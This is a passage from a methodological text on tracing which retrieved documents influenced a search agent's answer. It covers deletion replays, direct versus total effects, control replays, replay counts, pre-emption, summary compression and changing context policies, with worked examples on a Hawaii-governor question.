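Across four open models, scoring everything at once found 11–38% of the original sources, while working backwards found 82–94%. The scores mostly came from attention weights, which measure how strongly the model connects pieces of text as it processes them, but working backwards using deletions instead did nearly as well. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that language models produced the reference answers, so these figures, like SearchAtlas's F1 scores, measure agreement with a reading of the log rather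 than influence.

Long runs are hard for a simpler method too. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 runs on tasks such as banking and travel booking, some with more than 90 steps, and marked the earlier step most responsible for a given action. The simpler method adds the steps in their original order and credits each with the resulting rise in the action's probability. In their tests, it ranked the marked step first in only 36.9% of runs. In the worked cases, it would give the whole 0.7 to the document the agent read first if either document is enough, and to the one it read second if the model needs both.

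Working backwards does reveal the first passage's influence in the Hawaii run. The model wrote the query that retrieved the party passage, "Linda Lingle political party", so an investigator can score that query as if it were an answer. The investigator takes the context the model had when it wrote the query, deletes the first passage, and keeps the rest fixed. A large drop in the query's probability would show that the passage influenced the query, but not what the agent would have searched for instead or whether it would have found Lingle's party anyway. To learn that, the investigator has to let the agent search again.

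## Removing a document and letting the agent search again

We can estimate a document's total effect, including the effect of whatever it led the agent to find later, by replaying a logged run without the document and letting the agent continue searching.

### Replaying a run without one document

For the passage that names Linda Lingle in the Hawaii run, the steps are:

1. Rebuild the context the agent had after it sent its first query and before the results arrived.
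2. Give it the logged results without the passage.
3. Let the same model continue with a working search tool and the same limit on searches.
4. Compare its answer, its next query and its number of turns with those of the original run.

Everything before the removal comes from the log, so the two runs can't differ there. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a test of how well models diagnose failed agent runs, also checks that the run has been restored correctly. Before changing anything, its software repeats every recorded action and confirms that each observation matches the log byte for byte. This works because the agents act in a simulated online shop. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey by Liu and Li (2026), ranks replay as the strongest kind of evidence about what a step contributed, but notes that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing external services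 can prevent a faithful restart. Search agents are a fairly easy case because searching rarely changes anything, but the search tool must still return the same results for the same query.

The investigator also has to decide whether to replace the removed passage. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't replace it, so the agent reads nine passages instead of ten. They remove the passage from the results of only one step, so a later query could apparently retrieve it again.

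### Direct and total effects

Let $X = 1$ if the agent sees the document and $X = 0$ if the investigator removes it. Let $Z(x)$ be everything that then enters the context before the answer, including later queries and results, and let $Y(x, z)$ be the outcome, such as whether the agent answers "Republican". Then

$$\text{total effect} = E[Y(1, Z(1))] - E[Y(0, Z(0))]$$

$$\text{direct effect} = E[Y(1, Z(1))] - E[Y(0, Z(1))]$$

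In the second line, everything that followed the document stays in place, as in the frozen-context tests.

These definitions follow Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes what the aspirin does, while its direct effect is the effect it has when aspirin use is held fixed. To hold aspirin use at the amount each patient would naturally take, a researcher would have to observe the same patient with and without the drug, which is rarely possible. This is much easier with an agent, because the investigator can restart the same run twice.

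In the invented figures for the Hawaii run, the probability of "Republican" is 0.9 with both passages, 0.85 with only the passage giving Lingle's party, and 0.2 without the party passage. Suppose the agent always finds the party passage after reading Lingle's name in the first passage, and finds it 30% of the time otherwise. Without the first passage, the probability of "Republican" is then $0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.395$. The first passage therefore has a total effect of $0.9 - 0.395 = 0.505$, but a direct effect of only $0.9 - 0.85 = 0.05$. The other 0.455 comes from making the agent more likely to find the party passage.

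Those two parts add up to the total effect because the investigator measured the direct effect from the original run. If the investigator instead starts from the run without the passage and adds the passage back while keeping that run's later searches, the direct effect is only $0.41 - 0.395 = 0.015$. Adding that to 0.455 gives 0.47, which is less than the total. Pearl proves that the two parts always sum to the total in linear systems but not in general, so an investigator who reports both has to state which run they started from.

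Whether to let the agent search again depends on which effect the question is about. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studies how the presentation of documents changes which ones an agent cites, and it deliberately turns live search off. Letting the agent search again would mix the effect of presentation with the effect of finding different documents. The study swaps the positions of two documents or rewrites one, and its software does not run the model if any other field has changed.

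*A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) tests a system that retrieves stored notes while it solves arithmetic problems. The experimenters repaired some of the notes. On one set of problems, the repairs lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the system could retrieve different notes, but raised it by 1.5 points when it had to use the same ones. The paper calls the change in retrieval a confound, which it is if the question is whether the repaired notes are better. But if the repairs caused the change in retrieval, that change is part of their total effect.

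### What 23,322 deletions found

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues applied replay to search agents on a large scale. They drew 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, keeping only those for which a keyword search on the question returned every article needed for the answer in the top 50 results. About 70% of the questions require going through one article to reach another, and the rest compare two things. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, at temperature 0, so it always chose the most likely next token. After excluding 74 runs that ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 deletions, each followed by one replay.

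They scored each deletion by three differences, all positive if the document had helped:

- $\Delta_a$ is the fall in the answer's F1, here its word overlap with the correct answer.
- $\Delta_q$ is the fall in the quality of the next query's results, measured by how highly the search tool ranks the known supporting passages.
- $\Delta_e$ is the number of extra turns the agent needed.

They rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 over its observed range and added the three together. Since the ranges were −1 to 1, −1 to 1 and −2 to 3, the score is

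$$\text{CTU} = 1.4 + \frac{\Delta_a}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q}{2} + \frac{\Delta_e}{5}$$

Under Counterfactual Trajectory Utility (CTU), a deletion that changes nothing scores 1.4, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count a document as useful to the agent if deleting it scores any higher. This threshold is low enough that a document can count as useful even when the agent answers better without it. For example, if removing a document improves the answer's F1 by 0.3 but takes the agent one more turn, the score is $1.4 - 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.45$, so the document counts as useful.

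They compared this with a document's usefulness to a model without the search history. They gave the model the question and one document, then measured how much its answer improved over its answer with no document. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, which is practically zero.

| | Deletion hurt the agent (CTU above 1.4) | Deletion didn't hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Document helped the reader | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
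| Document didn't help the reader | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The paper calls the 8,331 documents in the lower-left cell "bridge documents", but a document can fall into this cell without supplying anything to a later query. The paper's own definition is stricter, requiring the document to introduce something that appears in the next query and in no earlier one.

The 35.7% figure also adds little to the correlation, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out. Only 3.30% of documents helped the reader, and 36.85% of deletions hurt the agent. If the two measures were independent, the bridge cell would hold $(1 - 0.0330) \times 0.3685 = 35.63\%$ of documents. The reader's average F1 was only 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without, so almost every document fell in the bottom row.

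Because the reader was so weak, the paper repeated the comparison, replacing the reader with two relevance scores from the search software. Of the 9,600 documents where both scores agreed, 27.2% were bridge documents. Independence again predicts almost the same figure, about 27.1%, although the paper treats this result as the stronger evidence.

The share of bridge documents rose from 22% when the replay took two turns to 42% when it took four, but the paper's own checks showed that the whole trend arises because extra turns raise the CTU score by definition. The paper therefore withdrew the interpretation that longer searches relied more on bridge documents.

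### Names that reach the next query

The researchers' explanation for bridge documents is that these documents give the agent a name to search for. To test this, they identified the people, places and other entities in the search results and divided them into two main groups. They called an entity discriminative if it appeared in at least one passage from an article that supports the answer and was more characteristic of such passages than of other passages. The comparison group contained entities found in no supporting article.

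The rates given earlier for names that reappear in the next query, 6.1% and 1.5%, come from these two groups. They are based on whole-name matches in 227,139 observations. When a single word of the name was enough to count as a match, the rates were 14.4% and 8.2%.

The difference is large and very unlikely to be chance, but it was measured by matching words rather than by replay. As the paper describes it, the measure doesn't exclude names that were already in the question or an earlier query. Supporting articles are often about something the question names, so some of the difference could come from the question.

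The results also do not link these names to bridge documents in particular. Discriminative entities from bridge documents appeared in the next query 5.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for those from documents useful on both measures. The second group had only 321 observations, and the order reversed under the looser matching rule, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

### Influence, or sensitivity to any change

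Deleting a passage changes the text the model reads, and even a small change can lead an agent to take different steps, even if it didn't need the deleted passage. Some replays would then turn out worse and others better. Several features of the results fit this explanation.

Answers improved slightly on average when a document was removed, with a mean $\Delta_a$ of −0.0225. The mean $\Delta_q$ was also negative, at −0.0482. Removing irrelevant passages may help, or the improvement may be chance, since roughly 25 deletions are compared with the same original run. Some deletions hurt the answer, but others improved it enough to offset them.

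The answers also changed often. The standard deviation of $\Delta_a$ was 0.41, and no single change can exceed 1, so at least 17% of deletions changed the answer's score. Yet only 7.5% of the documents contained the correct answer. Deleting bridge documents could explain the gap, but so could a general sensitivity to edits.

In the table of deletions, removing a document from which a reader can answer the question hurt the agent 34% of the time (262 of 770), slightly less often than removing any other document (37%), even though such a document is an obvious candidate for influence. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues can explain this by redundancy, since the agent may have read the fact elsewhere or known it already. But we would see the same result if the particular document hardly mattered.

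The table could look much the same even if no document had any influence. Suppose that any edit changes the result of 74% of replays, improving half of them and worsening the other half. Then 37% of deletions would seem to hurt, the median effect would be zero, and nearly 36% of documents would count as bridge documents. More data wouldn't correct this, because random gains and losses cancel in an average but not in a count of the documents whose deletion made things worse.

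A noisy score would also push the correlation towards zero, whatever the true relation between the two measures. So the study shows only that its measurements of usefulness to a reader and influence on an agent are unrelated; usefulness and influence themselves could still be related.

The Lingle passage is still a convincing example of a bridge document, and questions written to require two articles probably produced others. The study doesn't show how common they are.

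### The missing control

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that temperature 0 doesn't make a model perfectly repeatable, but they don't expect the remaining variation to change their overall conclusions. They don't report a replay with nothing removed or a control deletion (removing a passage that could not have mattered), so the paper leaves open whether that variation affects the conclusions.

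Evidence from other agents suggests that both are necessary. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran search agents twice on the same questions. An agent built on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answered roughly 17% of them correctly in one run but not the other. They also found that changing a single word of a query often produced very different search results.

Setting the temperature to 0 only partly helps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs by coding agents and found that repeated runs still diverged at temperature 0, usually within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and only the second fixed the bug.

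Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used the same hardware throughout, which should reduce this kind of variation, and a replay with nothing removed would measure what was left. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social deduction game, includes an unchanged replay of each saved position because its model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0. It also reuses the model's stored responses up to the first altered speech in both the changed and unchanged replays, so that chance differences can't arise before the change.

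Canale and Soulis go further and subtract the control from every result. They replace one action in a failed run and let the agent continue five times, then let it continue five more times from its original action, which they call a placebo. A repair's score is the difference between the two success rates. They found no placebo in the earlier replay methods they review. The placebo matters because outcomes can vary between replays even when nothing is changed. In their preliminary tests, 24 of 65 runs that had originally succeeded did so in fewer than four of five unchanged replays from an early point.

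Even an unchanged replay doesn't measure the effect of editing the context, so the investigator also needs a control deletion. One clean way is to plant a passage on an unrelated subject among the results before the original run, then delete it in a replay. If deleting such passages produced a CTU above 1.4 about 37% of the time, there would be no evidence that the real documents mattered more than filler. If it did so 5% of the time, most of the reported effect would be due to the documents' content. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could get a rougher answer from their existing data by checking whether deleting passages from the supporting articles did more harm than deleting other passages.

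Another check is to replace the document with a different passage of the same length, so that the length of the context doesn't change. *IG-Search* (2026) supports this indirectly. It trains search agents with a reward that compares the retrieved documents with a stand-in. The trained agents averaged 43.0% when the stand-in was a set of random documents and 40.3% when it was blank, which the paper attributes to the difference in length. Agents trained with low-ranked results for the same query as the stand-in averaged 41.4%, because those results still shared some of the topic. A replacement passage should therefore be about an unrelated topic.

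### Causal Agent Replay

Replay can also test the agent's decisions. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a chain of causes in which the model chooses an action from its context, a tool returns a result, and both enter the next context. The software changes one step, reruns the agent from there many times, and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval. It offers five interventions, shown here with examples from the Hawaii run.

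| Intervention | What changes at the chosen step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The model decides again from the same context | It writes its second query afresh |
| Action | The investigator dictates the action | It has to search for "Hawaii governors" |
| Observation | The investigator replaces the tool's result | The first results arrive without the Lingle passage |
| Context | The investigator edits the history | The Lingle passage disappears just before the answer |
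| Policy | Another model takes over from there | A larger model writes the remaining queries |

Removing a document from a set of results is an observation intervention. Shah's method for finding the step responsible for a failure instead resamples the agent's decisions, which is a problem because resampling one decision also resamples every decision after it.

Suppose a run has three steps, and only the second matters. It goes wrong 60% of the time, as it did in the logged run, and whenever it does, the answer is wrong. Redrawing the third step never corrects the answer. Redrawing the second corrects it 40% of the time, but so does redrawing the first, because the agent then has to take the second step again. Judged by the size of the effect, the first step looks as important as the second.

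Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, is to blame the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that is the second step, which is the correct one.

When many steps have some effect, the rule's choice can depend on the number of replays. Suppose redrawing the third step did rescue the run, but only 5% of the time. With 20 replays, the effect would usually be too small to detect, and the rule would pick the second step. With 200, it would probably be detectable, and the rule would pick the third, although redrawing the second helps far more often. It's therefore better to look at the effects of all the steps than to rely on the one the rule picks.

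The rule also identifies only one step, so Shah adds Shapley values for failures that happen only when two steps go wrong together. In a synthetic test with two such steps and one harmless step, the software gave the two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the harmless one about 0. The unrounded values add up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. In another synthetic test, the point-of-commitment rule found the step that mattered.

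Shah validated the method only on small synthetic models like these, where the causes are known in advance. The tests show that the calculations work, but not how well the method identifies causes in a real agent's run, where an edit can have effects of its own. Shah also measures only total effects. Isolating a step's direct effect would require both versions of the run to share the same random choices, which is difficult once their contexts differ.

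### How many replays it takes

To judge one document in one run, an investigator needs many replays with the document and many without it. If the agent answers correctly with probability $p_1$ in one group and $p_0$ in the other, and each group has $n$ replays, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

This is largest when both probabilities are near 50%, which is the case the table uses. The last column gives the total for testing every document in a run with three searches and ten documents per search, assuming all the documents from one search share a control group.

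| Replays per group | Standard error | 95% margin | Difference detectable 80% of the time | Replays for 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | ±0.31 | about 0.44 | 660 |
| 50 | 0.10 | ±0.20 | about 0.28 | 1,650 |
| 200 | 0.05 | ±0.10 | about 0.14 | 6,600 |

With 20 replays per group, an investigator could reliably detect the Lingle passage's invented total effect of 0.505, but would usually miss a document that raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Runs that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail need fewer replays. Canale and Soulis could use five per group partly because they kept only failed runs that rarely recovered by themselves, but someone investigating a particular answer can't choose runs that way.

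Near-even odds may be common for hard questions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked agents each question 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results was between attempts at the same question rather than between questions. They recommend 8 to 16 attempts per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Those numbers are for measuring an agent's consistency, and comparing two groups of replays may take more attempts.

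Their analysis also shows that, for a fixed number of runs, an average is most precise when the runs cover as many questions as possible. One replay for each of 23,322 deletions is therefore a sensible way to estimate the average effect of a deletion. But a single replay doesn't reliably show whether a particular document is a bridge document, because it can't separate the document's effect from chance.

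An investigator can run fewer replays by first choosing which documents to remove with a test that takes less compute. With the context frozen, an investigator who scored only the final answer would discard the Lingle passage, but one who scored each of the agent's queries would keep it.

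## What cannot be inferred when the agent revises its own search

A search agent chooses each search based on what it has already read. As a result, different histories can produce the same log, and some documents influence the answer without leaving a trace in the log.

### One log, two histories

Suppose two agents get the question about the party of Hawaii's 6th governor, and neither writes out its reasoning. The first doesn't know the answer. It searches for the 6th governor, learns Lingle's name, searches for her party, reads that she was a Republican and answers. The second learned these facts in training, but its instructions tell it to check facts before answering. It sends the same two queries, gets the same results and gives the same answer. The page about her party supplied the answer in the first run and only confirmed it in the second.

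If the two agents were equally likely to produce this log, the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is 1, and the log gives no reason to prefer either. SearchAtlas would draw the same graph for both runs. To tell them apart, an investigator has to intervene, for instance by removing Lingle's party from everything the search tool can return. The first agent could then only guess, while the second could still answer.

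Xiao and Yu (2026) largely avoided the problem in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* by generating 1,000 small fictional worlds with invented names and relationships.

For a real question, the investigator can extend the closed-book test by asking a separate copy of the model for its best answer before the first search and again after each result. If the copy answers "Republican" 5% of the time before seeing the party page and 95% of the time afterwards, the first account is much more likely. If it already gives that answer 95% of the time before seeing the page, the second account is much more likely. If the figure beforehand is 60%, neither account is quite right, because the model already leaned towards "Republican" and the page made it more confident.

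Testing a copy of the agent shows how such an agent tends to behave, but not which route the original took in the logged run, which happened only once.

### When the agent would have found a substitute

Suppose that an agent with a certain document answers correctly 90% of the time. Without it, the agent finds a substitute 80% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. When it finds no substitute, it is right 20% of the time. Without the document, its overall accuracy is

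$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

The document's total effect is therefore $0.90 - 0.76 = 0.14$. If the investigator deletes the document but keeps the later searches as they were, the agent cannot find a substitute, and the effect is $0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$.

In the Hawaii example, the total effect was the larger of the two because the first passage led the agent to another one. Here it is the smaller because the document made another search unnecessary. So neither figure is an upper or lower bound on the other.

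Someone who runs a search index and wants to know how much worse the agent would do without the document needs the 0.14. An auditor who finds that the document is a retracted study, and wants to know how much the answer depended on it given what else the agent had read, needs the 0.70.

Philosophers have a similar problem in defining causes. In 1973 David Lewis proposed a counterfactual analysis, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Cases of pre-emption are difficult for this analysis. Suppose Suzy throws a stone and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, but it seems obvious that Suzy broke it. Lewis's solution was to follow the chain of events. Once Suzy's stone is in the air and Billy has decided not to throw, the breaking does depend on the stone's flight.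 Freezing the later searches works in much the same way, since it tests whether the answer depends on the document after the agent has stopped looking for anything else.

In overdetermination, two stones hit the bottle together and either would have broken it. Similarly, an agent may have two documents in its context that are each enough for the answer, and the log then contains both. In pre-emption, the log contains only one because the agent never looked for the substitute, so the log doesn't show how easily the agent could have replaced the document it found.

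In 2000, Lewis revised his account to include changes in how an event happens as well as whether it happens. If Suzy had thrown a heavier stone, the bottle would have broken differently, but a heavier stone in Billy's hand would have made no difference. The equivalent test is to alter the document instead of deleting it. An agent that reads a false party for Lingle has less reason to look for a substitute than one that finds no party.

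To find out how replaceable a document was, the investigator should record in each replay whether the agent found a substitute and which one. If the substitute is a copy of the same press release, the investigator has to remove all the copies to test the influence of the original. With these figures, it would take about 110 replays per group to detect the total effect reliably, but fewer than ten to detect the effect with later searches frozen. The 80% applies only to one search index and one limit on searches, and on the live web it could change within weeks.

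### When a guess chooses the evidence

An early guess can make an agent's answer agree with what it read, even though we usually take such agreement as a sign that the reading mattered. Suppose an agent attempts a question about a singer 100 times. It first guesses one singer in 60 runs and another in the remaining 40, then searches only for the singer it guessed and gives that name as its answer. The documents agree with the answer in all 100 runs, but the agent would have given the same answers without reading anything, because the guess determined both which documents it chose and what it answered. The agent that settled on Bruno Mars without evidence may have worked like this.

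Xiao and Yu tested how a user's wrong guess affects what agents find. Each of their worlds contains 19–29 documents, typically under 20 words long, and the agent may make up to eight tool calls. The user suggests a wrong answer in one condition and nothing in another. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the search results included any document supporting the right answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and how much accuracy fell.

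| Model | Fall in runs that retrieved counter-evidence | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 15.2 |

Three larger Claude models lost no accuracy when given the user's guess. For the two GPT-5.6 models, the guess probably did much of its harm by changing their searches. Their logs would show evidence that agreed with the answer, but not what the agent had failed to retrieve. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more wrong answers even though they retrieved counter-evidence as often as before, so the contrary documents are usually in their logs. Some of the effect may be deference to the user, which wouldn't apply to a guess the model made itself.

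The agent's guess can also come from the search results. In another experiment, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right candidate, one supporting a wrong candidate and one neutral document. Placing the document for the wrong candidate ahead of the one for the right candidate made nine of the ten models choose the wrong candidate more often, by 7.6 to 66 points. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 never chose the wrong candidate in the 58 runs where it opened the right document, but chose it in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't open that document. MiniMax M2.5, however, chose the wrong candidate in 66% of the runs where it had opened the right document. A log that records which documents the tool returned but not their order would not show this influence.

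The effect also appears in research tasks, not only in tiny fictional worlds. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) ranked five competing beliefs about a research task by plausibility and started an agent built on GPT-4o from either the most or the least plausible one. When the agent started from the most plausible belief, later evidence invalidated 24.0% of the conclusions it had accepted along the way, compared with 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. On one of the two benchmarks, its reports contained 17.5% of the expected findings after the most plausible start and 12.9% after the least plausible.

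*Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports that most failures on BrowseComp come from errors in early exploration. It proposes a system that gives different hypotheses to independent branches of the search. An investigator can apply the same idea by starting several replays from different hypotheses and checking whether they reach the same answer.

If the answers differ, the investigator then tests whether the guess affected the answer directly or by changing which documents the model retrieved. The investigator gives one fresh copy of the model the documents from the logged run, without the guess, and gives another copy the documents from a run that started without a guess. If the first copy gives the logged answer 85% of the time and the second 25%, the selection of documents was enough to produce the answer. If both copies give it only 25% of the time, the guess probably affected the answer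 directly. This test works only for guesses that appear in the text, because a model may favour a candidate before it writes anything, and the investigator can't remove that preference.

### Evidence that rules a candidate out

An agent gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It then reads a page showing that the first candidate died too early to fit the question, which raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The page has doubled the second candidate's probability without mentioning that candidate. If the agent then names the second candidate as its answer, it probably won't cite the page, and a check of which documents support the answer will miss it.

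Deleting the page from the frozen context can reveal that it led the agent to reject a candidate, provided the agent hasn't already written down the rejection. The investigator should score the rejected name as well as the answer, because a candidate that becomes more probable without the page is the one the page had ruled out.

Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether a candidate disappeared from a run because the agent rejected it or forgot about it. In *RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 read failed BrowseComp runs to check whether the agents had explored the branches they planned to. At least one planned branch remained unexplored in 93.0% of GLM-4.7's failed runs and 83.4% of Tongyi DeepResearch's. GPT-5 was told that the runs had failed, which may have affected its judgement, and successful runs may contain fewer forgotten branches. Even so, an investigator shouldn't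 assume that the last page an agent read about a candidate led the agent to reject it.

A record of rejected candidates would help. The control software in DeepRewind stores the agent's claims and hypotheses in a graph linked to the evidence for and against them. When new evidence undermines a claim, the software marks it as contested, stale or retracted, but never deletes it. A language model fills in much of this graph. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't compare its predictions of how each conclusion would change the graph with known correct answers, so the recorded reason for a rejection could be wrong.

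A record that the agent can read may also change how it searches. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) had agents keep lists of what they still needed to know and what they had concluded. On HotpotQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an average of 2.52 paragraphs per question when later prompts included the lists, and 5.03 when it updated them but didn't see them again. A separate model should keep the record outside the agent's context so that the record doesn't affect the search, although that model can record only the rejections that the agent states.

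### When the agent rewrites its notes

Long searches can produce more text than a model can usefully keep in its context, so some agents summarise their work and start again. The RE-TRAC agent attempts the same question up to eight times. After attempt $t$, it compresses the trajectory $\tau_t$ and the previous summary $S_{t-1}$ into a new summary:

$$S_t = \text{Compress}(\tau_t, S_{t-1})$$

The agent begins each new attempt with a summary of its work so far instead of the documents, and its answer from the last attempt is final. The summary contains the best answer so far, the facts found and their sources, the conclusions drawn from them, and the remaining uncertainties. Stronger models must also list failed attempts, leads they never followed, and possibilities they discarded on weak grounds. GPT-4o-mini also summarises each opened page before the agent sees it.

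When an agent starts each attempt with only a summary of its earlier work, a fact from the first attempt must pass through seven summaries to reach the eighth, unless the agent finds it again. If each summary kept the correct link between a fact and its source 95% of the time, about 70% of the links would survive ($0.95^7 \approx 0.70$). Frozen-context tests don't help much here because the original document is no longer in the context to delete, and deleting the summary removes everything the agent had learned in earlier attempts.

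The summary also contains an earlier answer, which the model can use as a guess in its next attempt. Zhu and colleagues found in early experiments that the model could rely too much on the summary and keep following its earlier line of search. They added instructions to treat the summary with suspicion and search more widely. On 300 BrowseComp questions, OpenAI's model o3 got 56.1% right on its first attempt. After eight attempts, it got 71.7% right with the instructions and 68.9% without them.

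The choice of summariser can also affect the answer. The smaller of two models that Zhu and colleagues trained got 30.0% right with its own summaries and 38.5% with summaries by GLM-4.7, a much larger model. The larger trained model did about equally well either way. The smaller model's answers therefore depended partly on what the summariser kept.

An investigator can trace a document through such a run only if the log contains the full input and output of every summary. The investigator can then remove the document from the input to the first summary, regenerate that summary and let the later attempts continue from it. This estimates the document's total effect, but every new summary adds chance variation, so small effects will be hard to detect. A sentence that combines facts from several documents may also have no single source.

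Diehl and Lim's system, Evidence-Inference Reconstruction, produces a final answer that doesn't depend on the agent's notes. It keeps an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads. While it searches, the agent attaches the relevant sentences to each of its conclusions. When the search ends, a new call to the same model receives the question and all the stored sentences, but not the agent's conclusions or answer.

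In a run that Diehl and Lim recorded as an illustration, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It read that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but still settled on a wrong candidate. The final call, using only the stored text, correctly named Mary. The same documents led to two different answers, so a list of the documents alone would not have shown which one the agent would give.

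Similar differences appear in a larger test, where agents searched 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the final call's answers had an average F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) 21.20 points higher than the answers submitted during the search. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 6.88 points. The final call also used a different prompt, so leaving out the notes may not explain the whole gain.

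This makes an investigator's work easier, because the input to the final call is complete and the investigator can delete its sentences one at a time. But the agent's conclusions still influence the answer by affecting what the agent reads next. The stored links are also weaker evidence than they look, because the software checks that the agent has read the sentences it attaches to a conclusion, but not that those sentences support the conclusion.

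Diehl and Lim also tested the effect of evidence the agent had missed. In 1,248 cases, the final answer didn't match the reference and the agent had not read all the paragraphs it needed. When they added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, the answer matched in 26.84% of these cases, compared with 1.36% when they repeated the call with the original text. The missing evidence therefore affected the answers, but a test limited to the documents in the log could not have detected this. They could run this experiment only because the benchmark identifies the necessary paragraphs.

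### When the agent itself changes

The rules that decide what enters the context can change between runs, even if the model doesn't. In *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system called ContextEvo edits these rules automatically. If $I_{\le t}$ is all the information that has entered the system by step $t$, $P$ the context policy and $M$ the model, then the context $c_t$ and the next action $a_t$ are

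$$c_t = P(I_{\le t}), \qquad a_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

$P$ determines how search results enter the context, how the software condenses older material, and what the agent shares with any helper agents. ContextEvo uses a language model to check past runs for decisions that went wrong because information was missing, damaged, buried or mixed with irrelevant text. It then edits $P$ but not $M$. After two rounds, accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 98 held-out BrowseComp-Plus questions rose from 82.7% to 85.7%.

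The same model could give a different answer from the same search results because $P$ had changed, so the model's name alone doesn't identify the agent. The policy can also explain actions that look like choices about evidence. In one terminal task, the policy cut the middle out of a long file, and the agent went back to read parts of the missing section. An investigator who didn't know about the cut might conclude that the agent had found something especially interesting there.

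Some of ContextEvo's edits improve the record. For web research, it produced a policy whose condensed notes mark each clue as supported, refuted or unresolved and point back to the source document. ContextEvo can also test a proposed edit by changing the context at one decision and comparing up to five samples of the next action with and without the change. Li and colleagues stress that the test measures only the effect on the next action, not on the outcome of the task.

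Changes like these are a problem for any behavioural model fitted to an agent's past runs. Suppose one version of an agent stops searching 80% of the time after reading a decisive page, meaning one that settles the question, and 20% of the time after reading any other page. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a stop raises the probability that the page was decisive from 50% to 80%. The developer then retrains the agent to save searches, and it now stops 90% of the time after a decisive page and 75% of the time after any other. The ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability after a stop to 55%. An investigator using the old model would still report 80%.

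Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships observed under one government policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the new policy.

Changing the model can alter an agent's pattern of search. Sang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch's software with three different models under the same search policy. On BrowseComp, the median graph had 67 nodes with the original model, 21 with GPT-5 and 6 with Qwen3-32B. The share of queries that drew on more than one earlier result was 39%, 32% and 8%, respectively.

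Changing the task can matter as much as changing the model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a context policy that ContextEvo had developed for terminal tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The policy raised Luna's score on the terminal tasks by 2.56 points, but lowered it by 7.96 points on software engineering and 2.87 points on web research.

The best precaution is to log the versions of the model, prompt, search tool, limits and context policy, and to run every new version on a fixed set of questions with planted documents. The investigator can then fit a separate behavioural model to each version. This doesn't help with old logs if the developer has withdrawn the version that produced them, and the test questions may not resemble the question under investigation.

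When an agent learns from its own runs, a document may influence an answer even though the log for that answer contains no sign of it. For example, when ContextEvo edits a policy after reviewing old runs, documents from those runs can affect how the agent handles later questions.
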